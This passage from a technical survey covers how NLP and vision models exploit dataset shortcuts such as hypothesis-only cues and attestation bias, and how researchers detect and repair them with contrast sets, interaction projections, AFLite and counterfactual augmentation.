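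BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and there is little later evidence about exceptions in larger models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained three Llama models on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples had a spurious pattern. On one instruction-following task, average accuracy after preference training was 40.1% when 10% of examples had the pattern and 37.1% when 90% did. The loss is modest, but one such task is weak evidence about how models handle premises and hypotheses. The recent models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prompted did well without the familiar cues, which is more direct evidence.

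### Believing the hypothesis

A model that is only prompted may never have trained on the dataset, in which case the dataset's artifacts can't have taught it to ignore the premise. It may still ignore the premise because the text it was trained on attests to the hypothesis. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias.

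They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without a premise. They then paired it with a premise whose verb phrase they had replaced at random. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. A model that judged the relation would reject nearly all such pairs. (By the researchers' own check, 9.6% of the replacements accidentally did entail the hypothesis.)

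LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM-540B 2.0 times as likely to wrongly label a premise as entailing a hypothesis when the model had labeled the hypothesis itself true. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so pretraining alone can produce the bias.

The researchers found a second habit, which depends on both sentences but not on their meaning. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an entailment when the premise's wording was rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. This habit often leads to the right answer, because specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones and a specific statement often entails a general one.

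These ratios describe models from 2023 or earlier, which needed four worked examples in the prompt to do much better than chance. They aren't reliable estimates for current models.

The choice of repair depends partly on the cause of the shortcut. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attestation bias looks like the hypothesis-only effect but comes from pretraining rather than from artifacts in a labelled dataset. Even if a dataset were balanced so well that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on it scored at chance, a language model could still accept every hypothesis that matched what it learned in pretraining. Changing the names in a sentence can help separate the two causes, because it keeps the wording that carries most artifacts but turns a familiar fact into an unfamiliar claim.

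## Testing whether a trained model uses every part

Researchers must test the trained full-input model itself to find out whether it has learned to neglect part of its input. Some of these tests need no new data, while others need hundreds of hand-edited items. Results from the tests that take less work have more possible explanations.

The test that takes the least work is to measure accuracy on the hard subset, the items that the partial-input baseline gets wrong. A model that scores well there isn't just reproducing the baseline's predictions, but it may still use a cue the baseline missed. A poor score may come from unclear or mislabelled items.

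### Deleting or replacing a part

A more direct test is to blank out the premise given to the trained model and count how often its answer stays the same. Elazar and colleagues explain why this count is hard to interpret. The answer may change only because the blank is unfamiliar. It may also stay the same even if the model uses the premise whenever there is one, because the model may fall back on cues in the hypothesis when the premise is missing.

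Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test replaces premises at random, which avoids this problem because both sentences are ordinary text. It leaves out items that the model first labelled neutral, since neutral is usually also the correct label for a random pair. The test tries five random premises for each item and uses only the model's answers.

The method depends on random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand for each dataset. All of the MultiNLI pairs were unrelated, but only 70% of the SNLI pairs were, so they dropped SNLI. SNLI's captions describe similar scenes, and it is labeled on the assumption that "a man" in one sentence and "the person" in the other are the same individual. A premise about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a randomly paired hypothesis about a person walking over rough terrain.

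The test also works on images. On the balanced version of VQA, BLIP changed its answer in 65.1% of cases when given a random image and in 89.6% when given a random question. The paper treats more changes as a sign of more attention, so these figures imply that BLIP attends more to questions, although the paper's text states the opposite. Some of the unchanged answers were legitimate. In the hand check, the old answer was still right for 4 of the 25 questions with a new image, mostly because the answer to a yes/no question was still "no".

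Random replacement can't detect a shortcut that uses both parts superficially. A model that calls two sentences an entailment whenever they share many words will pass, because a random replacement shares few words with the other sentence and so changes the model's answer. Elazar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ordinary accuracy alongside the test. The two measures can move in opposite directions. GPT-3's accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4% when the prompt contained nine worked examples instead of none, while the share of answers that changed when the premise was replaced fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

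### Removing the interaction between the parts

A model can use both parts of an input without relating them. For example, it might score the text and the image separately and add the two scores. Its score for a label would then have the form f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), where a is the text and b is the image, so changing the text would change the score by the same amount whatever the image shows.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, measure how much accuracy a trained model owes to anything beyond such a sum. They run the model on every text in the test set combined with every image, including all the mismatched pairs. They then replace the model's score for item i with

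f̂(aᵢ, bᵢ) = averageⱼ f(aᵢ, bⱼ) + averageⱼ f(aⱼ, bᵢ) − averageⱼₖ f(aⱼ, bₖ)

The first term is the text's average score across all images, and the second is the image's average score across all texts. Both include the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. (One equation in the paper has a plus sign there, but its algorithm correctly uses a minus.) Hessel and Lee prove that, of all additive approximations to the model's scores, this one has the smallest squared error over all the pairs.

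The exclusive-or dataset, where "yes" is correct for "red" with "cat" and "blue" with "dog", illustrates what the projection removes. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is positive, and its score combines the correct relation with a weaker preference for "yes" whenever the input contains "cat".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Model's score | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
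| red | cat | yes | 3 | 1 |
| red | dog | no | −3 | −1 |
| blue | cat | no | −1 | 1 |
| blue | dog | yes | 1 | −1 |

The scores for "red" and "blue" each average zero, while those for "cat" average 1 and those for "dog" average −1. The projection keeps only the preference for "cat", and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Hessel and Lee first tried the method on synthetic data that no additive model can solve and on two visual question answering datasets whose builders had balanced them to require both parts. They then applied it to seven tasks built from social media posts with images, which nobody had balanced.

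| Task | Constant or random answer | Full model | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 50.0 | 99.6 | 49.4 |
| VQA, balanced version | 23.4 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| GQA | 18.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Sentiment of Twitter posts | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On the Twitter task, a purely additive classifier scored 76.1% and a more flexible one scored 80.9%. The flexible classifier kept almost all of its advantage after the projection, so it had mostly learned to use each part better by itself. A researcher who compared only the two scores would probably have attributed the difference to the interaction between text and image. The projection lowered the score by 2.4 points on one of the seven social media tasks and by little or nothing on the other six.

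The method runs the model on every possible pairing, so 500 items take 250,000 runs. For larger datasets, Hessel and Lee average the results over random samples of 500.

A model can use both parts and still show only a small loss after the projection, because an additive model may use both. Even a simple rule that combines them, such as "yes only if both features are present", survives the projection, because each feature can add to a score that passes zero only when both are present. Additive scores can express 14 of the 16 yes/no rules for two binary features, all but exclusive-or and its opposite.

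A large drop in accuracy after the projection shows that the model relies on an interaction between the inputs, but that interaction may not be the intended one. For example, a model that had memorized Feng and colleagues' code-word table would fall to chance, even though it understands neither sentence. Hessel and Lee note that the method also applies to premises and hypotheses. An SNLI premise by itself gives almost no information about the label, so the projected accuracy on SNLI should mostly reflect what the full-input model gets from the hypothesis alone.

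### Building a contrast set

Counterfactual edits allow more precise tests than shuffling existing parts, which leaves the resulting pairs to chance. A counterfactual edit changes one part slightly so that the correct label changes, and leaves the other part as it was. Any cue in the unchanged part that pointed to the original label now points to the wrong one. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, a term also used for a whole test made of such groups.

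Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built them for ten datasets. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. List the abilities that the dataset should test, such as counting or putting events in order.
2. Draw original items from the test set.
3. Make small edits to each one that exercise those abilities and change the correct label.
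4. Keep the edited items out of the training data, where they could give a model new cues to learn.

In one of the datasets, the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One original sentence described two similarly colored dogs face to face in one image. The editors made it false by changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly" to "differently". They also kept the sentence unchanged and replaced a photograph with a similar one that made it false.

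Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset make the edits, because they know best what it should test. The editors shouldn't look at a model's answers while they work, or the set will target that model's weaknesses. For many of the datasets, making about 1,000 edited items took roughly one person-week, though the effort varied a lot. The best models did much worse on the edited items than on the original test sets, by up to 25%.

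A contrast set can show that a model fails near a given item, but not that it would handle every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues call this "negative predictive power". An edit can also be wrong or ambiguous, so a second person should label the edited items without seeing the intended answers. Srikanth and Rudinger did this for their edited premises. Agreement for the SNLI items was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

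### Scoring pairs together

The usual score for a contrast set is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every item right. Accuracy on single items can hide the failure the set is supposed to expose.

Suppose a test has two possible labels, and each original is paired with one edited version that has the opposite label. A model that ignores the edited part sees effectively the same input both times and gives the same answer, so it gets exactly one item right in each pair. It scores 50% on items but never gets both items in a pair right. Random guessing also averages 50% on items, but gets both right in 25% of pairs.

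In general, let a be the share of items that a model gets right and p the share of pairs in which it gets both right. For a given a, p is highest when the model gets every pair either fully right or fully wrong, which gives p = a. It is lowest when no pair is fully wrong. Then a = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2a − 1. The pair score must therefore lie between these limits:

2a − 1 ≤ p ≤ a (and never below 0)

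At 75% of items, it can be anything from 50% to 75%.

| How the model answers | Items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the edited part | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Relates the parts in half the pairs and ignores the edited part in the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes on a quarter of the items | 75% | 56% |
| Solves three quarters of the pairs and gets both items wrong in the rest | 75% | 75% |

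The third and fourth rows differ by only six points, so it takes several hundred pairs to tell them apart. Scores from sets with different group sizes aren't comparable, because random guessing gets 25% of pairs right but only 6% of groups of four.

### Three studies with different conclusions

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a model whose success disappeared completely. Each item in their test has a claim, a reason and two warrants, which are statements that would connect the reason to either the claim or its opposite. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

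BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 training runs, close to the 80% average of people with no training in the task. But a version of BERT that saw only the two warrants reached 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in just one of the two warrants in 64% of items. The warrant containing it was correct in 61% of those items overall but only 52% in the test set, so BERT must have relied on other cues as well.

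Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every test item, negating the claim so that the other warrant became correct. Both copies have the same warrants, so a cue in the warrants that leads to the right answer in one copy leads to the wrong answer in the other. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this test, and its best run reached 53%. The wording of the negated claims probably didn't confuse BERT, since most of them already appeared elsewhere in the dataset. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. They didn't report pair scores, which would have shown whether BERT was choosing the same warrant regardless of the claim or guessing.

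Srikanth and Rudinger reached a more favorable conclusion about inference models, using the SNLI items whose premises they had rewritten. RoBERTa gave the new correct label for 73% of those items, averaged over the six kinds of label change. A word-counting classifier that saw both sentences got only 16% right, so the new labels don't seem to have been predictable from obvious words in the new premises.

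They also edited 300 items from a related task, in which a model judges whether an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, learning that a man is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is already eating. They changed the hypothesis but not the additional sentence, and RoBERTa was right in about 75% of cases. In a small group of items, it still predicted the old label with high confidence, which they attribute to cues subtler than single words. RoBERTa had scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test, so its 73% could reflect some reliance on cues there too.

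In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a contrast set for large language models from 7,611 questions in six commonsense tests, without writing any new text. They looked for pairs of questions in which each question's correct answer closely matched a wrong option of the other. If "the sun" answers one question and "the rain" answers the other, both questions can have those two options. A matching algorithm then found the largest set of such pairs in which no question appeared twice, 820 questions in all. A model that ignores the question can't beat 50% on this set, because the two questions in each pair have the same options but different correct answers.

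Balepur and Rudinger gave twelve language models both the questions and the options. They compared the models' rankings on the contrast set and the original tests using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so (without ties) only three or four pairs changed order. No model fell sharply, and Balepur and Rudinger concluded that choices-only shortcuts were not the main reason for any model's rank.

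That conclusion is about how the models rank. If all 12 had relied on the shortcut to a similar degree, all their original scores could have been inflated without changing the ranking. Comparing accuracy on the original and new questions wouldn't show whether this happened, because the original questions had up to eight options and the new ones have two. A pair score would better measure whether each model follows the question.

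The three studies are compatible if a model's use of a part depends on how well it can learn the relation between the parts. The argument test had 1,210 training items and requires world knowledge that those items don't supply, so BERT may have been able to learn only cues from them. SNLI has about 550,000 training pairs, and comparing two photo captions is much easier. The 12 language models saw only a few worked examples in the prompt, so they had little opportunity to learn cues specific to those tests.

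The researchers also drew different conclusions from similar numbers. When Srikanth and Rudinger's edits changed the correct label to neutral, RoBERTa-base changed its answer to match in 76% to 78% of cases. When Elazar and colleagues gave the same kind of model random premises from MultiNLI, it changed its answer in 73% of cases. Srikanth and Rudinger took their result as evidence that models use the premise, while Elazar and colleagues took theirs as evidence of inattention. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the experiments differ in dataset, in how closely the new premise resembles the old one, and in training time (two passes through the data against ten). Both suggest that the model usually uses the premise but neglects it in a substantial minority of cases.

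### Automated checks

Writing edits by hand takes a lot of work, and the writer has to suspect a cue in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for cues and the test of whether a model uses them. Its edits remove the cue and keep the correct label, which is the opposite of what a contrast set does. If the model then becomes less confident in the label that the cue suggests, it was probably using the cue.

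A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word". Each pattern is written as a line of code that is true or false for any item. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label in two separate portions of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites items to remove each pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed.

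On MultiNLI, the system reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten. Because a pattern can refer to both sentences, the ten included word overlap, which a partial-input baseline can't detect. Each model was trained three times, and in every run BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing high word overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. Removing negation lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

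Neither model passed the threshold for the pattern most strongly associated with its label, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as proof that a strong correlation in the data needn't affect the model, but their figures make it a doubtful example. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two patterns that BERT was counted as using. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few items for a reliable test. RoBERTa's results are better evidence for their point, because its predictions barely changed for three patterns that BERT used.

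Mistakes in the edits could also produce some of the measured effects. In a hand check of 100 edited items, 94 kept their correct label. If the correct labels of the other six really changed, even a perfect model would change its answers to them, which could lower the average probability by up to six points. A drop of three points was enough to count a pattern as used. The mistakes can't be spread evenly over all the patterns, because RoBERTa would then have shown larger drops on the three patterns it seemed to ignore, but the smaller effects are still uncertain.

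Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit changes more than the targeted pattern. For instance, to leave two sentences with at most two words in common, the language model may have to rewrite much of the text. When several patterns occur in the same item, the system removes them together, so each measured drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. The search also misses cues that no simple rule can express, such as topic or style.

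The patterns were still useful for repair. A training method that used them raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, the test in which word overlap is misleading. The standard deviation across three runs was 4.4 points.

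## Repairing the dataset

A team that has found a cue in its data can add items, reweight the ones it has, remove some, or rewrite them. Each repair tries to make the cue equally common under every label. In the invented dataset where "not" points to the right label in 950 of 1,000 items, that would take the following:

| Repair | What it takes to cancel the cue |
|---|---|
| Add | 900 new items in which the cue is wrong |
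| Reweight | Counting each of the 50 exceptions 19 times |
| Remove | Deleting 900 items in which the cue is right, which leaves 100 |
| Rewrite | Editing 450 items in which the cue is right so that it becomes wrong |

Reweighting takes the least work, but it adds no new examples, and a large network may memorize the 50 exceptions. Real datasets also tend to have thousands of weak cues rather than a single strong one, so researchers have looked for ways to cancel many cues at once.

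### Adding a second image

To find second images for VQA's questions, Goyal and colleagues showed workers each question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original image. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images, almost twice as many as VQA.

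For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Sometimes the object the question asked about was too small to affect the similarity search, and sometimes other answers were rare, as when a worker needed a banana that wasn't yellow. The method therefore tends to miss questions with very predictable answers. For about 9% of the questions, the new image had the same answer as the old one.

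The table compares a question-only model with a similar network that also sees the image.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | With the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2 | 54.4 |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4 | 47.6 |
| Balanced, original size | Balanced | 41.5 | 49.2 |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0 | 51.6 |

The question-only score fell by about seven points and stayed far above zero. A question-only model can get one image right in each pair, as well as the unpaired questions, so it can score at most about 55% on the balanced data. The image added 6.2 points on the original data and 8.6 on the full balanced set. Some of the benefit of adding items comes from having more data. The strongest model gained three points when it trained on the full balanced set instead of a balanced set of the original size.

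Pair scores show more clearly how much of the problem remained. One model got both images right for 13.5% of pairs when trained on the original data and for 17.7% when trained on the balanced data. The share of pairs in which it gave both images the same answer fell from 59.9% to 49.4%.

### Putting every claim under both labels

In fact verification, a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied FEVER, a large fact-verification dataset built from Wikipedia. BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, compared with a majority baseline of 33.3%. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation, and 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims.

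BERT might have learned some of the facts during pretraining. To check, the researchers trained a simpler claim-only network twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its success didn't depend on pretrained representations.

They then built a symmetric test set. For each original pair, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that had the same relation to each other but stated a contrary fact. Crossing the old and new texts gives four pairs:

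| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refutes | Supports |

Every claim appears once under each label, and so does every piece of evidence. Because of this exclusive-or pattern, a model that uses only one part can't exceed 50% accuracy, whatever words or phrases that part contains. A model can still use a shortcut that involves both parts. For example, it could label these four pairs correctly by checking whether the same nationality appears in both texts.

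The set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. On the new pairs, the leading FEVER system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. The drop may be somewhat larger than random originals would have produced, because the researchers used only originals that the leading system had labelled correctly, and those are more likely to contain a helpful cue.

Schuster and colleagues judged a symmetric training set too expensive, so they reweighted the existing one. Each training example i gets a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is positive. For a phrase w and a label c, the remaining bias is

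b(w, c) = total weight of examples with w and label c / total weight of examples with w

An optimizer chooses the α values to minimize the sum, over all phrases, of the largest b(w, c), plus a penalty that keeps the extra weights small. After reweighting, the share of "did not" occurrences that were in refuted claims fell from 83% to 35%, close to the one third expected if the phrase gave no cue.

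Flattening these cues helped only a little. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER's own pairs. The gain isn't much larger than the variation between training runs. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.1%, give or take 1.5 points, for ordinary BERT on the symmetric test. Combinations of words may still have predicted the label after the reweighting, or BERT may have memorized the heavily weighted exceptions. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points on this test from training against a claim-only bias model.

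### Replacing easy wrong answers

When a program can produce many wrong answers, a builder can keep only those that a classifier finds hard to reject. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, called this adversarial filtering. Their test gives a video caption and the start of the next one, and asks which of four endings follows. The right ending usually comes from the real caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per item, and the filter worked as follows:

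1. Assign nine candidates to each item as its current wrong endings.
2. Split the items at random and train classifiers on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, find wrong endings that the classifiers rank below the real one, and swap two per item for unused candidates that the classifiers rank higher.
4. Split the items again and repeat until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

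The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and common words, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then screened out endings that were plausible or ungrammatical. The dataset of 113,000 questions cost $23,000, about 20 cents each. People scored 88% on it, and the best model scored 59.2%.

The researchers warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, and BERT soon learned to use them. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG with the context and 74.8% with the endings alone. With the context removed and the words in each ending shuffled, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on the intact items.

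The HellaSwag paper first tried filtering candidate endings like SWAG's against BERT, but BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. The old language model's writing was too different from human writing, and a filter can only choose among the candidates it has. With candidates from GPT, a better generator, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. HellaSwag therefore combines GPT's endings with a BERT filter. On the finished test, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

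Filtering also tends to keep "wrong" endings that are reasonable, since a classifier can't reject those either. Before human screening, people chose the right ending for only 60% of HellaSwag's video captions. Several rounds of replacing plausible wrong endings raised this to 94%.

### Deleting predictable items

AFLite, which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), needs no supply of spare answers because it deletes whole items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

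1. Train a language model on a small random sample of the data, then set that sample aside. (WinoGrande gave up 6,000 of its 53,000 items this way.)
2. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a fixed list of numbers.
3. Train many simple linear classifiers, each on a different random part of the data, and let each predict the labels of the items it did not see.
4. Score each item by the share of these predictions that were correct.
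5. Delete a batch of the highest-scoring items above a chosen threshold, and go back to step 3 until too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) used a simple version with 20 classifiers and a single round of deletion, removing every item that the classifiers got right more than 80% of the time. But repeating the loop seems to matter. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 72.1% after one round with one model and 62.6% after the full procedure, though both left the same number of items.

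Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different models in step 2. The fourth column below is the difference between the second and third columns.

| Version of SNLI | RoBERTa, both sentences | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | Gain from the premise | BERT, both sentences | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 training items | 92.6 | 72.0 | 20.6 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Random 92,000 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 17.9 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
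| Filtered with ESIM (138,000 left) | 78.9 | 53.6 | 25.3 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Filtered with BERT (109,000 left) | 71.4 | 49.5 | 21.9 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| Filtered with RoBERTa (92,000 left) | 62.6 | 48.5 | 14.1 | 57.0 | 77.8 |

ESIM, the oldest and weakest of the three models, gave the best result for a test meant to require the premise. It removed most of the hypothesis-only advantage and increased the gain from adding the premise. Using RoBERTa instead lowered the hypothesis-only score by only another five points but the full-input score by sixteen. AFLite works from numbers that represent both sentences together, so with a strong model it can predict and delete items that are easy because the relation between the sentences is plain. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items. People also did worse on the remaining items.

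They also tested whether a milder filter, which kept 182,000 items, could improve training. On HANS, they scored only items that a model relying on overlap would wrongly call entailments. Accuracy on the three kinds of overlap rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random subset of the same size gave lower accuracy than training on the full data for all three. But a model that merely became less likely to answer "entailment" would also improve on these items, and scores on most of the other tests barely changed.

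Filtering can also distort comparisons between models, because the remaining items include an unusually large share of the filter model's mistakes. Suppose models A and B each label 800 of 1,000 items correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If a builder deletes 600 items that A gets right, A's score on the remaining 400 falls to 50%, while B's stays at about 80%. The effect was milder in the SNLI results, where RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the full data, by 9.6 points after filtering with BERT and by 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa. Filtering doesn't always change the ranking, though. BERT-Large was still the best model on HellaSwag, even though it had been the filter.

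### The dispute over balancing

Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that meeting this condition would not remove every shortcut, and that going further would remove what a model is supposed to learn. They describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter more aggressively and larger models then solve the filtered datasets. The best score on HellaSwag, for example, rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two.

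In Schwartz and Stanovsky's example of too little balancing, the only training sentences are "very good" and "not bad", labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labeled negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model can memorize that "very good" is positive and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this. But in the exclusive-or problem, only the pair of features determines the label, so balancing pairs leaves nothing to learn. They leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough of the signal.

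Balancing a dataset to remove shortcuts can also remove the relation a model should learn. Paired inputs partly avoid this problem because only the hypothesis or the claim needs to be uninformative by itself. In Schuster and colleagues' symmetric set, no word or combination of words in the claim gives any information about the label, so I(Y; claim) = 0, but the claim and evidence together still determine the label. The problem returns for shortcuts that span both parts, since balancing all of those would remove the relation too.

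Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that even perfect balancing would be undesirable. People leave most context unstated, so a reader needs defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on a dataset in which gifts please and displease people equally often would not learn that default. The two suggest adding more examples of negation, sarcasm and similar contexts, letting models abstain when the text doesn't determine the answer, and relying less on large training sets. They concede that balancing removes some harmful correlations and that some defaults, such as social stereotypes, are unwelcome.

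In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) asks which correlations should be removed from a dataset. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein recommends removing correlations like the one with "pizza", where changing the word wouldn't change the label, because they are likely to fail on other data.

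He also shows how unnatural a dataset would be if no word correlated with the label. In his small model of reviews, a sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If writers negate 10% of sentences under each label, a positive adjective still indicates praise 90% of the time. For every part to be uninformative on its own, the subject must be unrelated to the sentiment and writers must negate exactly half of the sentences under each label.

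This test doesn't settle how to treat negation, the most familiar case in language inference. Adding or removing "not" often changes whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, so "not" resembles "amazing" more than "pizza". Eisenstein acknowledges that neither his criterion nor that of Gardner and colleagues singles out negation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features, which correlate with the label but are also needed to determine it, are the more common kind in language tasks. A model should not learn to ignore them, so the data should remove the correlation between "not" and the label but keep items in which "not" affects the label.

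Eisenstein concludes that telling the two kinds of correlation apart takes knowledge of the task. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to tell them apart automatically, assuming that a network learns the unwanted feature first. They studied photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually match the species. Ordinary difficulty scores, which rate an item by how badly a model does on it, mostly reflected the background. A clear picture of a bird could count as hard because its background was unusual.

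One data selection method trains a model that favors the items it finds easy, so that it learns the background, and a second model that learns what the first leaves unexplained. Each model scores every item for difficulty, and the selection includes items with and without the usual background. Training on the selected 10% of the data raised accuracy on the worst group by 11.3 points. This is encouraging for data selection, but the inputs were single images, and the assumption that a network learns the shortcut first could fail on pairs. If a network learned a legitimate feature first, the method would treat that feature as the shortcut.

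### Choosing a repair

Rewriting is usually worth the effort for a test set. A few hundred originals are enough for a symmetric set, though someone should check whether simple overlap rules solve the new items. If the cue comes from a difference between two sources of answers, producing all the answers in the same way makes more sense than filtering them afterward.

Adding items suits a training set when workers can easily find natural counterparts, as they could for most of VQA's questions. It keeps the original data and adds new information. Questions left without a counterpart need a separate score because they still contain the original cue.

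Reweighting is a sensible first attempt when the team can list the cues and already has many varied exceptions to them. It takes little labor, and the team can use a small symmetric test to check whether it worked. If there are only a few dozen exceptions, collecting more is likely to help more than increasing the weight of those few.

Removal works best on large, repetitive datasets. RoBERTa lost only about four points on SNLI when trained on a random sixth of the data, so much of the data was redundant. If the aim is to make models use the rest of the input, the filter should be a partial-input model, or at least a weak one. Builders should compare the result with random deletion, as with the pruning of VSI-Bench, and measure human accuracy again. They should also avoid ranking models on a test that one of them was used to filter.

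Some correlations are better left in the training data. A fact checker that must follow its evidence should not learn to favor familiar claims, but an assistant that often has to answer without evidence needs some of the same knowledge. For the assistant, the team can keep that knowledge in the training data and use a balanced test to check that the model follows the evidence when it contradicts that knowledge.

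## Training on counterfactual pairs

Schuster and colleagues judged a symmetric training set too much work to build. Counterfactual edits take less work because they change only one part of each item, and they can be used for both training and contrast sets. Researchers call training data with such edits counterfactually augmented data.

### How editors make the pairs

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to edit SNLI items. Each worker received an item and a target label, and had to make that label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For each of the two other labels, one edit could change only the hypothesis and another only the premise, so each original received four edits.

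Three other workers then judged every edited pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept an original only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. Workers spent roughly four minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it.

The first three rows below come from the dataset. The two edited premises are invented, to complete the set.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
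|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction |
| Edited hypothesis | (unchanged) | The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |
| Edited hypothesis | (unchanged) | The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
| Edited premise | An older man raises his eyebrows in surprise. | (unchanged) | Neutral |
| Edited premise | An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | (unchanged) | Entailment |

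The original hypothesis now appears once under each label, so nothing in it, including the word "no", can predict the label across those three items. The same is true of the original premise. But each edited hypothesis appears under only one label, and its writer knew that label, as SNLI's first workers did. Editing hypotheses can therefore put a cue back into the data.

The training set has 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits. Across all splits, *PairCFR* (2024) counts 2,266 originals and 9,064 edits.

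### What the edits changed

Kaushik and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier and an ordinary BERT model on several versions of the data.

| Model | Training items | Original test items | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only | 500,000 originals | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| Hypothesis-only | 8,300 originals | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
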